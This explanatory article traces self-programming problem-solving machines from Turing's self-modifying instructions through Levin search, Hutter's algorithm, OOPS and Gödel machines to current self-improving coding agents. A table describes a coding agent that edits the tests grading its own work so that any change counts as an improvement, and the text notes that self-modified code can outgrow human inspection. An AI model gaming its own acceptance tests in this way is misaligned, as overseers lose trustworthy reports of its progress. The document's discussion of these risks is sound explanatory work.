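# Self-Programming Problem-Solving Machines and the Aim of Finding Out What They Can Do

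## Fixed programs and programs that change themselves

A self-programming system is a computer program that writes and keeps changes to the code that determines its own later behaviour. People build such systems to solve problems better than the first version could, and a few have aimed for a system that would take on any problem. The idea is about as old as the electronic computer. *Lecture to L.M.S. Feb. 20 1947*, a talk by the English mathematician Alan Turing (1947) to the London Mathematical Society, described a machine that alters its own instructions. No computer of the kind he had in mind was running yet. For decades afterwards, self-programming systems worked only in narrow domains. That began to change in the 2020s, when foundation models (large neural networks trained on broad data) became good enough at writing code that a program could pass its own source to one and get back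 a usable revision.

Some people build these systems for a particular job. Others mainly want to find out what the system can do, so they leave it room to try things that nobody asked for. It is hard to encourage useful new abilities this way without also encouraging unwanted exploration.

### Why a program can edit itself

A program is a list of instructions, and data are the values that the instructions work on. In a payroll program, the data are hours and rates of pay, which change every month, while the instructions that multiply them stay as the programmer wrote them. This is a fixed program because its instructions stay the same however long it runs. In early computers, a circuit read each instruction and carried it out. For a program in a modern language such as Python, another program, called an interpreter, does this.

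Inside the machine, instructions and data are both numbers in the same store. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, gave the example of an instruction to add the number in storage position 6809 to the number in position 4302 and put the result back into 4302. The machine might store this instruction as 6809430217, where the final 17 stands for that kind of addition.

So a program can change its own instructions with ordinary arithmetic and no special equipment. Suppose this instruction, 6809430217, is in position 2000 and the number 100 is in position 3000. A second instruction, 3000200017, then adds 100 to whatever is in position 2000. The sum is 6809430317, and the next time the machine reaches position 2000 it will add into position 4303 instead of 4302. Adding 1 instead of 100 would have changed the 17 to 18, which is the code for a different operation.

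Self-modification was a practical programming technique before it was part of a theory of intelligence. In a 1947 lecture, reprinted in *The Essential Turing* (2004), Turing explained how the Automatic Computing Engine, a computer he had designed for Britain's National Physical Laboratory, could construct an instruction and then obey it. One use was to end a repeated calculation, such as one that improves a value *u* until *au* is very close to 1. At each pass, the machine computes a quantity that is 1 if the gap |1 − *au*| is below 2⁻³¹ and 0 otherwise, and adds it to the instruction at the fork in the program. Adding 0 leaves the instruction unchanged, so the calculation repeats until the gap is small enough, when adding 1 produces a different instruction that takes the machine out of the loop.

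The lecture also describes the general form of the interpreter. A universal machine reads a description of another machine from its tape and, at each step, looks up what that machine would do. All the complexity of the imitated machine is in the description, so editing the description produces a different machine without changing the hardware. The program that the description specifies can do this editing itself.

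### Turing's two remarks

Late in the lecture, Turing went beyond loops and asked his audience to imagine a machine whose first instruction tables (his term for programs) could modify themselves if good reason arose. After some time, he said, the instructions might have "altered out of all recognition" while the machine still did worthwhile calculations. It might even be getting the results its makers first wanted, but much more efficiently. He compared the machine to a pupil who had learnt much from his master and added much more by his own work, and he felt that one would then have to regard it as showing intelligence.

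He also limited the claim. People want a machine that can learn from experience, he said, and letting it alter its own instructions provides the mechanism, "but this of course does not get us very far". He did not explain why, but the arithmetic above suggests a reason. Altering an instruction takes one addition, but the great majority of possible alterations are useless, so the hard part is finding a good one and recognising it as good. Turing remarked in 1950 that most of the programs one can put into a machine make it do something we cannot make sense of.

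In his 1947 lecture, Turing also asked for more memory and for the machine to have contact with people. The planned machine would hold about 200,000 binary digits, and he thought real progress might need a few million, even in a limited field such as chess. Contact with people would let the machine adapt to their standards. He warned against expecting it to build up a great many instruction tables on its own, since no man adds very much to the body of knowledge either.

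By 1950 Turing had added a purpose to self-modification, and a way of checking progress towards it. He wrote that a machine that observes the results of its own behaviour can "modify its own programmes so as to achieve some purpose more effectively". He also proposed starting from a simple "child machine", making changes to it, and letting the experimenter judge which changes were better. He likened the changes to mutations and the experimenter's judgement to natural selection. He hoped that this would be faster than evolution, because an experimenter who can trace the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that will cure it. With a program in place of the experimenter, this process is quite close to the systems of the 2020s.

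Turing asked how a machine's rules can change if they should describe how it will react whatever happens to it. He answered that the complete rules stay fixed, and only a more limited set of rules, which hold temporarily, changes. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States. In the arithmetic example, the circuit that treats 17 as addition stays the same, while the number in position 2000 changes. Every self-programming system has some such fixed layer, and systems differ in how much of the rest can change.

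### What may change

Many programs improve with use without programming themselves. The perceptron, an early neural network that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt described in 1958, is a simple case. It stores what it has learned in weights, the numbers by which it multiplies its inputs. After each example it applies one rule,

$$w_{\text{new}} = w_{\text{old}} + (y - \hat{y})\,x,$$

where *x* is the input, *ŷ* the network's answer and *y* the right answer. If the answer was right, nothing moves. If it was wrong, the weights shift so as to make that answer less likely next time. After a million examples the weights may look nothing like the first ones, but the rule is the same rule. For this reason Ren, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems*, count the perceptron and Arthur Samuel's checkers program of 1959 as learning systems only.

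The border is less clear than this suggests. Ren and colleagues also describe networks, going back to work by Jürgen Schmidhuber in 1993, that learn to modify their own weights, so the way they learn also changes. These networks change continuous numbers where other systems change lines of code. Ren and colleagues call both "self-improvement". "Self-programming" is a narrower term that covers changes to weights only where the system can also rewrite the procedure that sets them.

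Most current systems avoid the difficulty by leaving the weights alone. They are agents, meaning systems that choose and carry out actions over several steps to complete a task. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent as a language model plus a "harness", the ordinary code around the model. The harness, which others call the scaffold, composes the model's input, processes its answers, calls outside tools, tracks the state of the work and repeats the cycle until the task is done. It is a modest amount of readable code, so a model that can write software can rewrite it. Ren and colleagues note that changes to the harness are usually faster to make and easier to undo than changes to the weights, which consolidate ability more slowly but more stably.

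The improver, the part that proposes changes to the system, can also change. So can the acceptance test, the rule for deciding whether to keep a proposed change.

| What may change | What typically stays as the builder left it | A familiar example |
|---|---|---|
| Data | All the instructions | A spreadsheet whose owner types new figures under the same formulas |
| Weights | The learning rule and the surrounding code | A spam filter that adjusts its numbers when a user marks a message as junk |
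| Scaffold | The weights and the acceptance test | A coding agent that writes itself a new tool for viewing files |
| Improver | The acceptance test | A coding agent that rewrites the prompt by which it picks its next change |
| Acceptance test | Only what lies beyond the system's reach, such as limits on the computer it runs on | A coding agent that edits the tests that grade its own work |

The spreadsheet is a fixed program, and the spam filter is a program that learns by a fixed rule. The scaffold is the first example of self-programming. Only the system in the last row can rewrite its acceptance test, which lets it make any change count as an improvement.

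### One round of the loop

A current self-programming system has an improver, an acceptance test, and a solver that works on the problems people give it. Many also have an archive of earlier versions from which new ones may branch. The system's scope is the set of actions and resources that the people responsible for it have authorised.

The solver and the improver may be separate programs or one program in two roles. The acceptance test may be a person's judgement, as it was in large part for EURISKO, a program of the early 1980s that modified its own problem-solving rules. Ren and colleagues report that EURISKO's success depended heavily on a user who interpreted the output and removed unproductive rules by hand. The test may also be a mathematical proof, as in the Gödel machine, a theoretical design by Schmidhuber. Today it is most often a score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with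 a scoring rule.

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that changes itself and tests the changes on coding benchmarks. It began as a coding agent with two tools, one for running commands and one for viewing and editing files, but only whole files at a time. One of its changes was to add a viewer that works by lines.

Suppose the agent has to fix a bug near line 2,300 of a 4,000-line file. When it opens the file, all 4,000 lines go into the model's input, though perhaps only forty matter. To fix the bug, it has to write out the whole file again, and any mistake in doing so introduces a new bug. The attempt fails, and a log records what happened.

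The improver, which here is the same agent with a different assignment, now gets the log and proposes that the viewing tool accept a first and a last line number. The agent then receives its own proposal as a programming task. It finds the file in its scaffold that defines the tool, adds the two parameters, and saves the result as a new version. The old version stays in the archive unchanged.

The new version then goes through an acceptance test, even though the change looks useful. Zhang and colleagues point out that the effect of an extra tool depends on the model and the setting, and that a tool which suits one set-up may confuse an agent in another. The new agent first attempts a few tasks that check whether it can still edit code. If the change has broken the editing tool, the agent is not developed further, because it can neither do the work nor change itself again. If it passes, it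 attempts a larger set. Suppose the old version solved 10 tasks out of 50 and the new one solves 14. The new version joins the archive, and the next round may start from it or from its parent.

If the next round starts from the new version, the agent will read its own source code through the new viewer. A change prompted by a failed repair job will then be part of what the agent uses to make further changes, and so would a harmful change that the test missed.

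The quality of the proposals depends on the information the improver receives. According to *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026), most work so far has focused on the archive and how to choose from it, while each change is still based on one agent's log of one attempt at one task, typically a recent failure. Its system instead compares several agents' attempts at the same task. Even a single log provides more guidance than Turing's machine had for picking one number to add to another. Ren and colleagues observe that earlier systems had to search through low-level code or raw weights. A foundation model narrows that search by proposing changes that at least resemble what a programmer might try.

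### Inspecting the first version

To predict what a fixed program will do next month, its builder can read the code today. The code may be hard to read, and the program may still surprise its author, but the same code will run next month. A spam filter that keeps learning is harder to predict this way, because nobody can read next month's weights in advance. Its form is still known, since it will continue to take in a message and output a verdict on it.

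Neither assurance holds for a self-programming system. The first version of the agent above contains no line viewer, and an inspector could not tell from its code that the second version will have one, let alone what the fortieth will have. If the language is general enough, as Python is, later versions can in principle contain any procedure that a computer can carry out. An inspector's approval of the first version therefore does not cover later ones.

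Turing wrote that the teacher of a learning machine is often "very largely ignorant" of its inner workings, even if he can partly predict how the pupil will behave. He contrasted this with normal computing, where the aim is to have a clear mental picture of the machine's state at each moment. Zhang and colleagues similarly worry that repeated self-modification could produce code whose internal logic is too complex for people to interpret. Their archive helps somewhat because it records which version came from which and what changed, but a person can review those changes only after they have been made.

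The builder can examine in advance only the parts of the system that the loop cannot change. In the experiments of Zhang and colleagues, these included the model's weights, the procedure that chose which agent to modify next, and the process that maintained the archive. The agents also ran in isolated environments, with a strict time limit on every run.

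## What it means for a machine to solve arbitrary problems

Saying that a machine can solve arbitrary problems could mean that it can express any computable procedure (one that a computer could carry out with enough time and memory), that it can find a solution whenever one exists, or that it can do so in a reasonable time. A self-programming agent written in Python could in principle turn into any program, but this supports only the first claim. A typewriter can produce the text of any proof, but it has no way of finding one. Even a search that is certain to find a proof may take longer than the age of the universe.

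### The General Problem Solver

Despite its name, the early program General Problem Solver, or GPS, could not solve every kind of problem. Newell, Shaw and Simon (1959), who described it in *A General Problem-Solving Program for a Computer*, wrote it to reproduce how college students solved logic problems while thinking aloud. GPS works with objects and with operators, which turn one object into another as a saw turns logs into boards. In chess, the objects are positions and the operators are legal moves. In a mathematical system, the objects are theorems and the operators are rules of inference.

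GPS's main method is means-ends analysis. It compares the current object with the target, picks the most important difference between them, and looks up an operator that affects differences of that kind. If the operator does not fit the current object, GPS sets a subgoal of changing the object until it fits, and works on that subgoal in the same way. After applying the operator, it compares the result with the target again.

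In one worked example, GPS turns R·(¬P ⊃ Q) into (Q ∨ P)·R, where · means "and", ∨ "or", ¬ "not" and ⊃ "if … then". R is on the wrong side, so GPS applies a rule for swapping sides and gets (¬P ⊃ Q)·R. This expression has a ⊃ where the target has a ∨. The first rule GPS finds for changing connectives applies only to expressions that already contain a ∨, so using it would mean removing the same difference first. GPS rejects that subgoal as no easier than the one it came from. The next rule turns ¬P ⊃ Q into P ∨ Q, and another swap produces the target. The derivation took 16 goals and subgoals, and a proof that (tan + cot) sin cos = 1 took 33.

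Newell and colleagues called GPS general because they had separated its methods from the subject matter, so it could use the same ones for logic and trigonometry. But for each subject, a person first had to specify the objects, the operators and the kinds of difference, and rank the differences by importance. For logic, the person also supplied the table of which operator affects which difference, although Newell and colleagues thought a program could easily work this out. They introduced means-ends analysis with the example of a parent whose car won't start on the way to nursery school. The parent needs a battery, so needs a repair shop, and so needs a telephone. GPS could have attempted this problem only after someone had represented cars, shops and telephones as formal objects and operators.

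Even with a formal problem, the search could become unmanageably large. If all twelve logic operators applied at every step, there would be 12¹⁰, or about 62 billion, sequences of ten steps. Means-ends analysis skips most of them, but it saves time only when reducing the listed differences leads towards the solution.

Although GPS itself remained a fixed program, the paper also observed that writing a computer program fits the same scheme. The objects are the possible contents of the memory, the operators are the machine's instructions, and the problem is to find a sequence of instructions that leads from one given state to another.

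### Levin's universal search

In 1973 the mathematician Leonid Levin published a search method that needs only a way to check an answer, not a list of differences. For example, finding two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051 takes some work, but checking 83 and 97 takes one multiplication.

For a problem with such a check, trying every candidate will eventually find a solution if one exists. Achille and Soatto (2025), in *AI Agents as Universal Task Solvers*, point out that one could prove a theorem without studying mathematics, by checking every possible proof until a correct one turned up. The time this takes grows exponentially with the length of the solution.

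Levin's method goes through programs instead of answers, because a long answer may come from a short program. A few lines of code can print a million digits of π. The difficulty is that some programs never stop, so a search that ran them one after another would get stuck on the first of these. Levin's search therefore gives every program a limited share of the time. In the form in which Schmidhuber (2004), in *Optimal Ordered Problem Solver*, presents it, there are three steps:

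1. Set a total budget of T steps, starting with T = 1.
2. Run each program for no more than its share of the budget, which for a program of L bits is 2⁻ᴸ × T steps, and check whatever it outputs. The time for checking comes out of the same share.
3. If no output passes the check, double T and go back to step 2.

The shares add up to no more than the whole budget as long as no program is the beginning of another, a rule that telephone numbers also obey. Suppose that some program of L bits produces a correct answer, and that running it and checking the answer takes t steps. The search will find this answer once the program's share is large enough:

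$$2^{-L}\,T \ge t, \quad\text{that is,}\quad T \ge 2^{L}\,t.$$

Finding a 20-bit program that runs for 1,000 steps takes about 10⁹ steps, because 2²⁰ is about a million. Finding a 40-bit program with the same running time takes about 10¹⁵. The repeated rounds and the doubling multiply these figures by four at most. A computer that carries out a billion steps a second would do 10⁹ steps in one second and 10¹⁵ in about 13 days. It would need more than 36,000 years to find a 60-bit program, which is shorter than eight characters of ordinary text.

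Theorists still call the method optimal because the factor 2ᴸ depends on the program, not on the size of the problem. If some program factorizes numbers quickly, Levin's search is slower by the same constant factor whether the numbers have ten digits or ten thousand, and the usual notation for running times ignores such factors. Schmidhuber quotes Levin as saying, "Only math nerds would consider 2⁵⁰⁰ finite." A factor of 2⁵⁰⁰ corresponds to a program of 500 bits, which is about one line of code at eight bits a character.

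Trevisan (2010), in *The Program-Enumeration Bottleneck in Average-Case Complexity Theory*, studied whether the running time of a universal search could grow only polynomially with the length of the program it finds, for example as the square or cube of that length. There is reason to doubt this, because such a search would prove P = NP, meaning that whatever is quick to check is also quick to solve, which most computer scientists believe is false. For any puzzle with a short answer that is quick to check, one of the candidate programs just prints the answer and is hardly longer than the answer itself, so the search would find it quickly.

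### Proofs in place of checks

Levin's search is of little use where checking an answer takes about as long as computing it. Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, gives the example of multiplying two large tables of numbers. His algorithm replaces the check on each answer with a proof about the program that produces it. It starts from a specification of the problem, such as a slow program that is known to be right, and runs three processes side by side:

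- One process, with 10% of the time, goes through all possible proofs. It looks for proofs that some program always gives the same results as the specification and never exceeds a certain running time.
- Another, also with 10%, calculates what those time limits amount to for the input at hand.
- The last, with 80%, runs whichever program has the lowest limit so far, in longer and longer stretches.

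For any program *p* with such a proof, the total time on an input *x* is at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p,$$

where $t_p(x)$ is the proven limit on the running time of *p* and $\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time it takes to calculate that limit. The numbers $c_p$ and $d_p$ do not depend on *x*. Levin's factor of 2ᴸ has shrunk to 5, so if a much faster way of multiplying tables exists, and somebody could prove it correct and fast, Hutter's algorithm will eventually run within about five times its speed. Nobody has to discover the faster method first.

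The exponential growth is now in the constants, whose bounds Hutter calls "tremendous". $d_p$ contains a factor of 2 raised to the combined length of the program and its time limit, and $c_p$ contains a factor of 2 raised to the length of the proof. For a proof of only 1,000 bits, the estimate for $c_p$ is more than 10³⁰⁰ steps. These steps are needed only once, however many answers a user wants, but the physical limit that Schmidhuber cites for a one-kilogram computer is about 10⁵¹ operations a second.

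The algorithm also covers fewer problems than "all" suggests. For some functions, every program has a faster alternative, and Hutter avoids this difficulty by considering only programs that have proofs. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) explains that "well-defined" means a solution can be formally proved correct and its time limits are provably quick to compute. Hutter says his main result "does not help at all" for "poorly specified problems", a restriction that GPS also had forty years earlier.

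His AIXI agent, from about the same time, works without a specification. It receives observations and rewards from an unknown environment and chooses actions to collect as much reward as possible. An example from Schmidhuber shows why this is a different kind of problem. In the *n*th round, an agent may open one of two boxes. The left box contains 100*n* Swiss francs and the right box 2ⁿ. The left box is better for the first nine rounds, but in the tenth it holds 1,000 francs and the right box holds 1,024. A search for whatever has worked best so far would choose the left box again, while an agent that had worked out the pattern would switch.

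AIXI looks for patterns by considering every program *q* that could be generating its environment and that agrees with everything observed up to now. Shorter programs count for more. It then follows the policy π with the highest value of

$$\sum_{q} 2^{-\ell(q)}\, R(\pi, q),$$

where $\ell(q)$ is the length of the program in bits and $R(\pi, q)$ the future reward that the policy would earn if *q* were the true environment. No computer can carry out this calculation exactly. To find out which programs agree with the observations one has to run them all, and there is no general way to tell a slow program from one that will never produce its next output. Hutter, Legg and Vitanyi (2007), in *Algorithmic probability*, say that weights of this kind are not computable, so in practice one can only approximate them. Hutter also designed a computable version, which does better than any other agent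 limited to time *t* and space *l*, but it takes time of the order of *t* × 2ˡ. If *l* is 100 bits, that is about 10³⁰ times *t*.

### Reusing earlier solutions

Levin's search and Hutter's algorithm reuse nothing from earlier problems. Schmidhuber's Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) takes a series of tasks in order and keeps the program that solved the most recent one. It spends half its time on programs that begin with that solution and the other half on new programs. It must test a new program on every task so far, but it tests an extension of the old solution only on the current task, because the old solution already solves the earlier ones. As in Levin's search, the time limit doubles until a program works.

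OOPS never alters a stored solution, but a later program can call it or edit a copy of it. A later program can also change how likely the search is to try each instruction next, so the programs OOPS finds can partly change its search procedure. The rules for sharing time and undoing failed attempts stay fixed. According to Schmidhuber's analysis, OOPS takes at most eight times as long as an ideal search that starts from the same probabilities, apart from hardware overheads.

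Schmidhuber tested OOPS on the Towers of Hanoi. The player has to move a stack of disks from one peg to another using a third, moving one disk at a time and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With *n* disks this takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which for 30 disks is more than a billion. He reports that the planning software of the time, which searched through sequences of moves, tended to fail beyond 15 disks. OOPS searched through programs instead, and the program for this puzzle is short because it can call itself. To move *n* disks, it moves the top *n* − 1 out of the way, moves the largest, and puts the others back on top.

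Even so, OOPS with its 71 starting instructions could not solve the Towers of Hanoi for more than three disks in a week on a personal computer. Schmidhuber then gave it easier tasks first: writing *n* ones followed by *n* twos, for *n* up to 30. Its programs for the first five were clumsy and worked only for those cases. At the sixth, after about 0.3 days, it found a five-instruction program that called itself and worked for every *n*. About three days later, OOPS had a ten-instruction program that solved the Towers of Hanoi for any number of disks, which it ran successfully for up to 30. OOPS took four days to complete all 60 tasks and tested about 94 billion beginnings of programs.

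The first three of the ten instructions raise the probability of the instructions that occur in the ones-and-twos program, including those for defining a procedure and making it call itself. Only the remaining seven solve the disk problem. With the raised probabilities, the chance of the complete program was 9.3 × 10⁻¹¹. Without them, the chance of the seven-instruction solution was 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁴, and the search would have taken years. Schmidhuber puts the speed-up at "1000 or so".

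This was real reuse, but Schmidhuber chose the training tasks and openly describes the other help he gave. He represented each peg by a number, gave OOPS instructions for moving a disk and relabelling pegs, and raised the starting probabilities of the instructions most likely to help. He also calculates that if he had kept only the seven instructions the solution uses, the solution's probability would have been about 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ without training, some 13,000 times higher than OOPS achieved by learning. A well-chosen language can therefore save more time than experience does, but a language restricted in this way can no longer express every program. OOPS also does not invent easier tasks for itself, and working through a badly chosen series can take longer than solving the final task alone.

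Achille and Soatto give a general account of how much experience can speed up the search for a solution. They credit Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the theory behind AIXI's weights, with observing that experience shortens the descriptions of useful programs and so reduces the factor 2ᴸ. According to their own theorem, the logarithm of the greatest possible speed-up equals the amount of information shared by the training data and the solution. Each shared bit can halve the search time, so a speed-up of 1,000 requires about ten bits. The theorem assumes a reliable way to check answers, but Achille and Soatto concede that in most real problems, part of the work is learning what counts as a good answer.

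Faster hardware does little to extend the search to longer programs. Schmidhuber estimates that a computer with the mass of the sun, working at the physical limit, might take one minute to find an additional 200-bit program that runs for 10²⁰ steps. A 300-bit program of the same kind would still take centuries to find.

### What no program can do

Turing proved in 1936 that some problems have no general solution even with unlimited time. The best known is the halting problem: deciding, for any program and input, whether the program will ever stop. Suppose a program H always gave the right answer. One could then write a program D that takes the text of a program and uses H to determine whether that program stops when given its own text as input. If H's answer is "stops", D runs for ever, and otherwise D stops. Given its own text, D does the opposite of what H predicts, so H cannot always be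 right.

A universal search may therefore never be able to establish that a problem has no solution. Until 2019, nobody knew whether 42 was the sum of three whole-number cubes, with negative numbers allowed. Then Andrew Booker and Andrew Sutherland found a solution in numbers of 17 digits. Until they found it, their search would have looked the same as a search for a solution that does not exist. No program can determine, for every equation of this general type, whether it has a solution in whole numbers.

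A theorem that Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953 matters more directly for self-programming systems. It concerns properties of what a program computes, rather than of how its text is written. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, then no program can decide, for every program, whether that program has it. One such property is adding any two numbers correctly. To find out whether a program *p* stops, one could write a new program that runs *p*, discards the result, and then adds its two inputs. The new program adds correctly if *p* stops, and never reaches the addition if it does not. A perfect test for correct addition would therefore solve the halting problem.

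Because of the same obstacle, no acceptance test can correctly decide for every possible change whether the program still does what it should. A test can try the new version on a limited number of cases, or it can reject every change that comes without a proof. Hutter's algorithm requires a proof for programs that solve an outside problem, and Schmidhuber's Gödel machine requires one for changes to its own code. The theorem still allows many proofs about particular programs.

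Strictly speaking, neither theorem applies to a real computer, because its memory is finite. If it runs long enough, it must either stop or return to an earlier state, after which it will repeat itself forever. But the machine that Turing planned in 1947, with 200,000 binary digits of memory, would have had 2²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ possible states, so waiting for a repetition is impractical.

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997, are about speed. They imply that all search methods perform equally well on average over all possible problems, if every problem is equally likely and no method looks at the same candidate twice. For example, if each of three closed boxes may or may not contain a coin, there are eight possible arrangements. Whichever box one opens first, it contains a coin in four of the eight. Whatever one finds there, each unopened box contains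 a coin in exactly half of the remaining arrangements, so the first box gives no guidance on where to look next.

Schmidhuber replies that real problems are not drawn at random like this. Teachers set exercises that resemble the previous ones, and an engineer who improves a design starts from the best one so far. He adds that infinitely many problems, such as one for each whole number, cannot all be equally likely. So the theorems describe a situation that practical problem solvers are seldom in. The reply seems right, but it is a large concession, since a machine can then be quick only on problems that share some structure with its language or its experience, not on arbitrary ones. If the answer to a problem is a random string of *n* bits, the shortest program that prints it is usually about *n* bits long too, and Levin's search is no faster than trying every string.

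### "Any computable task"

In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) describe self-programming agents that can also edit the code that generates their improvements. They write that these agents can in principle improve themselves for "any computable task". They argue that Python is Turing-complete, meaning it can express whatever a universal Turing machine can compute, so an agent free to edit any code could build any computable machine.

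This shows that the agent can express a solution. The agent could already do so before its first change, as can any program that can write and run Python. This ability therefore cannot explain why one agent improves and another does not.

Whether the agent would find the solution depends on how it searches. Levin's method guarantees every program a share of the time, in proportion to 2⁻ᴸ for a program of length L. In *Hyperagents*, a foundation model with fixed weights writes the changes for a limited number of rounds, and the model's probability of proposing each change takes the place of 2⁻ᴸ. *Single-Agent Policy Tree Search With Guarantees* (2018) adapts Levin's search in a similar way. A policy assigns probabilities to sequences of actions, and the probability of the sequences that reach the goal limits the search time. If a model proposes a working change once in a thousand attempts,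 a thousand attempts will probably be enough, but if it does so once in 10¹⁵, the change is possible in theory and will not happen in practice. A guarantee for every computable task would require that every working program has a nonzero probability, that the search can go on without limit, and that each task comes with a reliable check.

Experiments are needed to find out how long a solution takes. Zhang and colleagues report gains in coding, reviewing papers, designing rewards for robots and grading mathematical solutions. They acknowledge that these results come from finite benchmarks with fixed kinds of task and evaluation, and "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement".

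Achille and Soatto would also want to know how much computation the gains required. They argue that a system with a reliable way to check its solutions can, given enough computation, reach high scores by brute force without learning anything that carries over to other tasks, so a fair measure is success per unit of time or computation. By that measure, a new version of an agent is worse than the old one if it solves twice as many tasks but uses ten times as much computation.

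## Keeping a change only when it is proved useful

The strictest test for accepting a change to a self-programming system is a mathematical proof that the change will help. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003; last revised 2006) describes a machine designed around this test. The machine may rewrite any part of its own software, but only after it has found such a proof. Schmidhuber named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed in 1931 that a formula of arithmetic can refer to itself. Hutter's algorithm also requires proofs but, unlike a Gödel machine, it cannot replace the part of itself that searches for them.

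### The parts of the machine

The machine starts with two programs, a solver and a proof searcher. The solver works on the machine's tasks from the first step and can be any existing method, good or bad, such as a standard program for learning from rewards. The machine keeps using this original solver until the proof searcher finds a proof that a change would be useful.

A utility function, a formula that gives each outcome a number, defines what counts as useful. In Schmidhuber's main example it is the expected sum of future rewards,

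$$u(s, Env) = E_\mu\left[\sum_{\tau = t}^{T} r(\tau) \;\middle|\; s, Env\right],$$

where *s* is the state of the machine, *Env* the state of its surroundings, *t* the current step, *T* the last step of the machine's life and *r*(τ) the reward at step τ. The letter μ stands for the probabilities with which the surroundings respond. Steps that the machine spends on looking for proofs are steps in which it may earn less, so the formula takes the cost of the search into account.

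Proofs need premises, and the builder supplies these as axioms:

- Hardware axioms describe how each instruction changes the memory. For example, the number that marks the next instruction goes up by one at each step unless the program jumps elsewhere.
- Reward axioms fix what actions cost and what inputs are worth. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, the total goes up by 3 whenever a certain pair of input bits is 11.
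- Environment axioms contain whatever the builder knows about how inputs depend on outputs. They can be as weak as the assumption that some computable process generates the inputs.
- Initial-state axioms describe the memory at the start, including the text of the machine's own program.
- The remaining axioms cover arithmetic, probability and the utility function.

A program can contain a full description of itself without being circular. Programmers have long known how to write a program that prints its own text.

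The proof searcher tests short programs that write proofs and divides the time among them much as Levin's search does. These programs can lengthen a proof only through a few special instructions. One adds an axiom, and another applies a rule of inference to two earlier lines. Since no instruction can add an invalid line, nobody has to check the finished proof. Another instruction records the contents of part of the memory as a theorem, because running a calculation is sometimes the quickest way to prove its result. Each proof-writing program can also write a candidate for the machine's new software, which Schmidhuber calls *switchprog*.

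### The target theorem

The machine acts on only one kind of theorem:

$$u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 1),\, Env(t_1)\big] \;>\; u\big[s(t_1) \oplus (switchbit(t_1) = 0),\, Env(t_1)\big].$$

Here *t*₁ is a moment in the near future, and *switchbit* is a single bit of memory. If the bit is 1, the machine hands control to *switchprog*, and if it is 0, the old program continues. The sign ⊕ means that the rest of the state stays the same. In words, expected utility is higher if the machine switches at *t*₁ than if it keeps running the old program, which would keep searching for other changes.

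The target theorem includes a future time, *t*₁, because checking and switching take time. Once a proof ends in a target theorem, a short routine checks whether *t*₁ is still far enough ahead. If it is, the routine sets the bit, waits until *t*₁ has passed and starts *switchprog*. *Switchprog* may overwrite everything except a few parts reserved for the hardware, such as the clock and the inputs. It could replace the stored utility function if that change scores higher under the old one.

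Schmidhuber gives the example of a machine that could earn the maximum reward by pressing a lever repeatedly, while its original solver is busy with a long set-up phase that earns nothing. Suppose the machine runs for a million steps, each press takes one step and earns 1, and nothing earns more per step. At step 1,000 the searcher has a candidate program that would start pressing after step 1,010 and earn 998,990 in total. If finding and checking any other program takes until at least step 1,100, and the set-up phase lasts longer than that, continuing the search cannot earn more than 998,900. The proof needs only these two bounds, not the exact value of either choice or the details of the other programs the searcher would have found.

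### Why Schmidhuber calls the changes optimal

A system that accepts any change that beats its current version can get stuck at a local maximum, where every small change makes things worse although something much better exists. Suppose the lever program deletes the proof searcher to save memory, and a second lever yields 5 per press. The program still beats the unfinished set-up phase. But if the searcher would soon have found the second lever, continuing the search is worth more than switching, so the target theorem is false.

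Schmidhuber's global optimality theorem generalises this to any utility function that can be written as a formula, provided the axioms are consistent, meaning that they do not lead to a contradiction. Under these conditions, whenever the machine switches, switching has higher utility than waiting for the proof searcher to produce an alternative later. The proof is short because the right-hand side of the target theorem is the utility of continuing the search, which already takes into account every alternative the search might find.

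The same reasoning applies to changes that affect later changes. Both sides of the inequality include everything that happens until step *T*, including later rewrites. A proof that a new proof searcher is worth installing therefore covers what that searcher will later do, so the machine needs no separate level of software to judge changes to its improver.

But "optimal" has a narrower meaning here than it might seem. The alternatives are only those that this searcher would reach in the remaining time, so a better program that it would never find does not count. The theorem also applies only to changes that the machine makes. If the searcher never proves anything, the machine keeps a poor solver for its whole life without violating the theorem. The axioms can also be consistent but false. If one wrongly states that a lever never breaks, the machine may prove that it should give up everything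 else to press the lever.

### What the machine cannot prove

Gödel showed that if a program can list a consistent set of axioms rich enough for arithmetic, some true statements can't be proved from them. These may include statements that a certain rewrite is useful. Schmidhuber accepts this limit and adds that one can construct environments and utility functions for which the machine never proves any target theorem. This doesn't trouble him, because without a proof "humans cannot do much either". His reply seems too quick, since engineers adopt changes every day because the changes worked in trials. A Gödel machine can use trial results only if its axioms allow it to prove something from them.

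Rice's theorem raises a similar worry, that only trivial improvements may be provable. Schmidhuber's answer to this one is better. He argues that the theorem concerns infinitely many possible inputs, while a machine with a limited life encounters a limited number of events, and that many results that follow from special assumptions are useful in practice.

*The Self-Improvement Problem*, by Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026), proves that every acceptance test must make some sacrifice of this kind. As in the halting problem, a candidate program can run the test on its own text and do the opposite of what the verdict implies. A test that always stops must therefore accept some changes that are not improvements or reject some that are improvements. Moser and colleagues acknowledge that this result is close to Rice's theorem, but they extend it to an easier task, in which a program only has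 to pick an improvement from a list that contains one. This is also impossible in general, because which candidate on the list is the good one can depend on which one the program picks. Letting the test use randomness doesn't help, even if it is allowed to be wrong a third of the time.

A Gödel machine with true axioms never accepts a bad change, but it misses some improvements. How many it misses depends largely on how long proofs take to find. Its initial search, like Levin's, takes time that grows exponentially with the length of the proof-writing program it has to find. Schmidhuber points out that the machine can replace this slow search with a better one as soon as it proves that the switch is worthwhile, but it has to find that first proof with the slow search.

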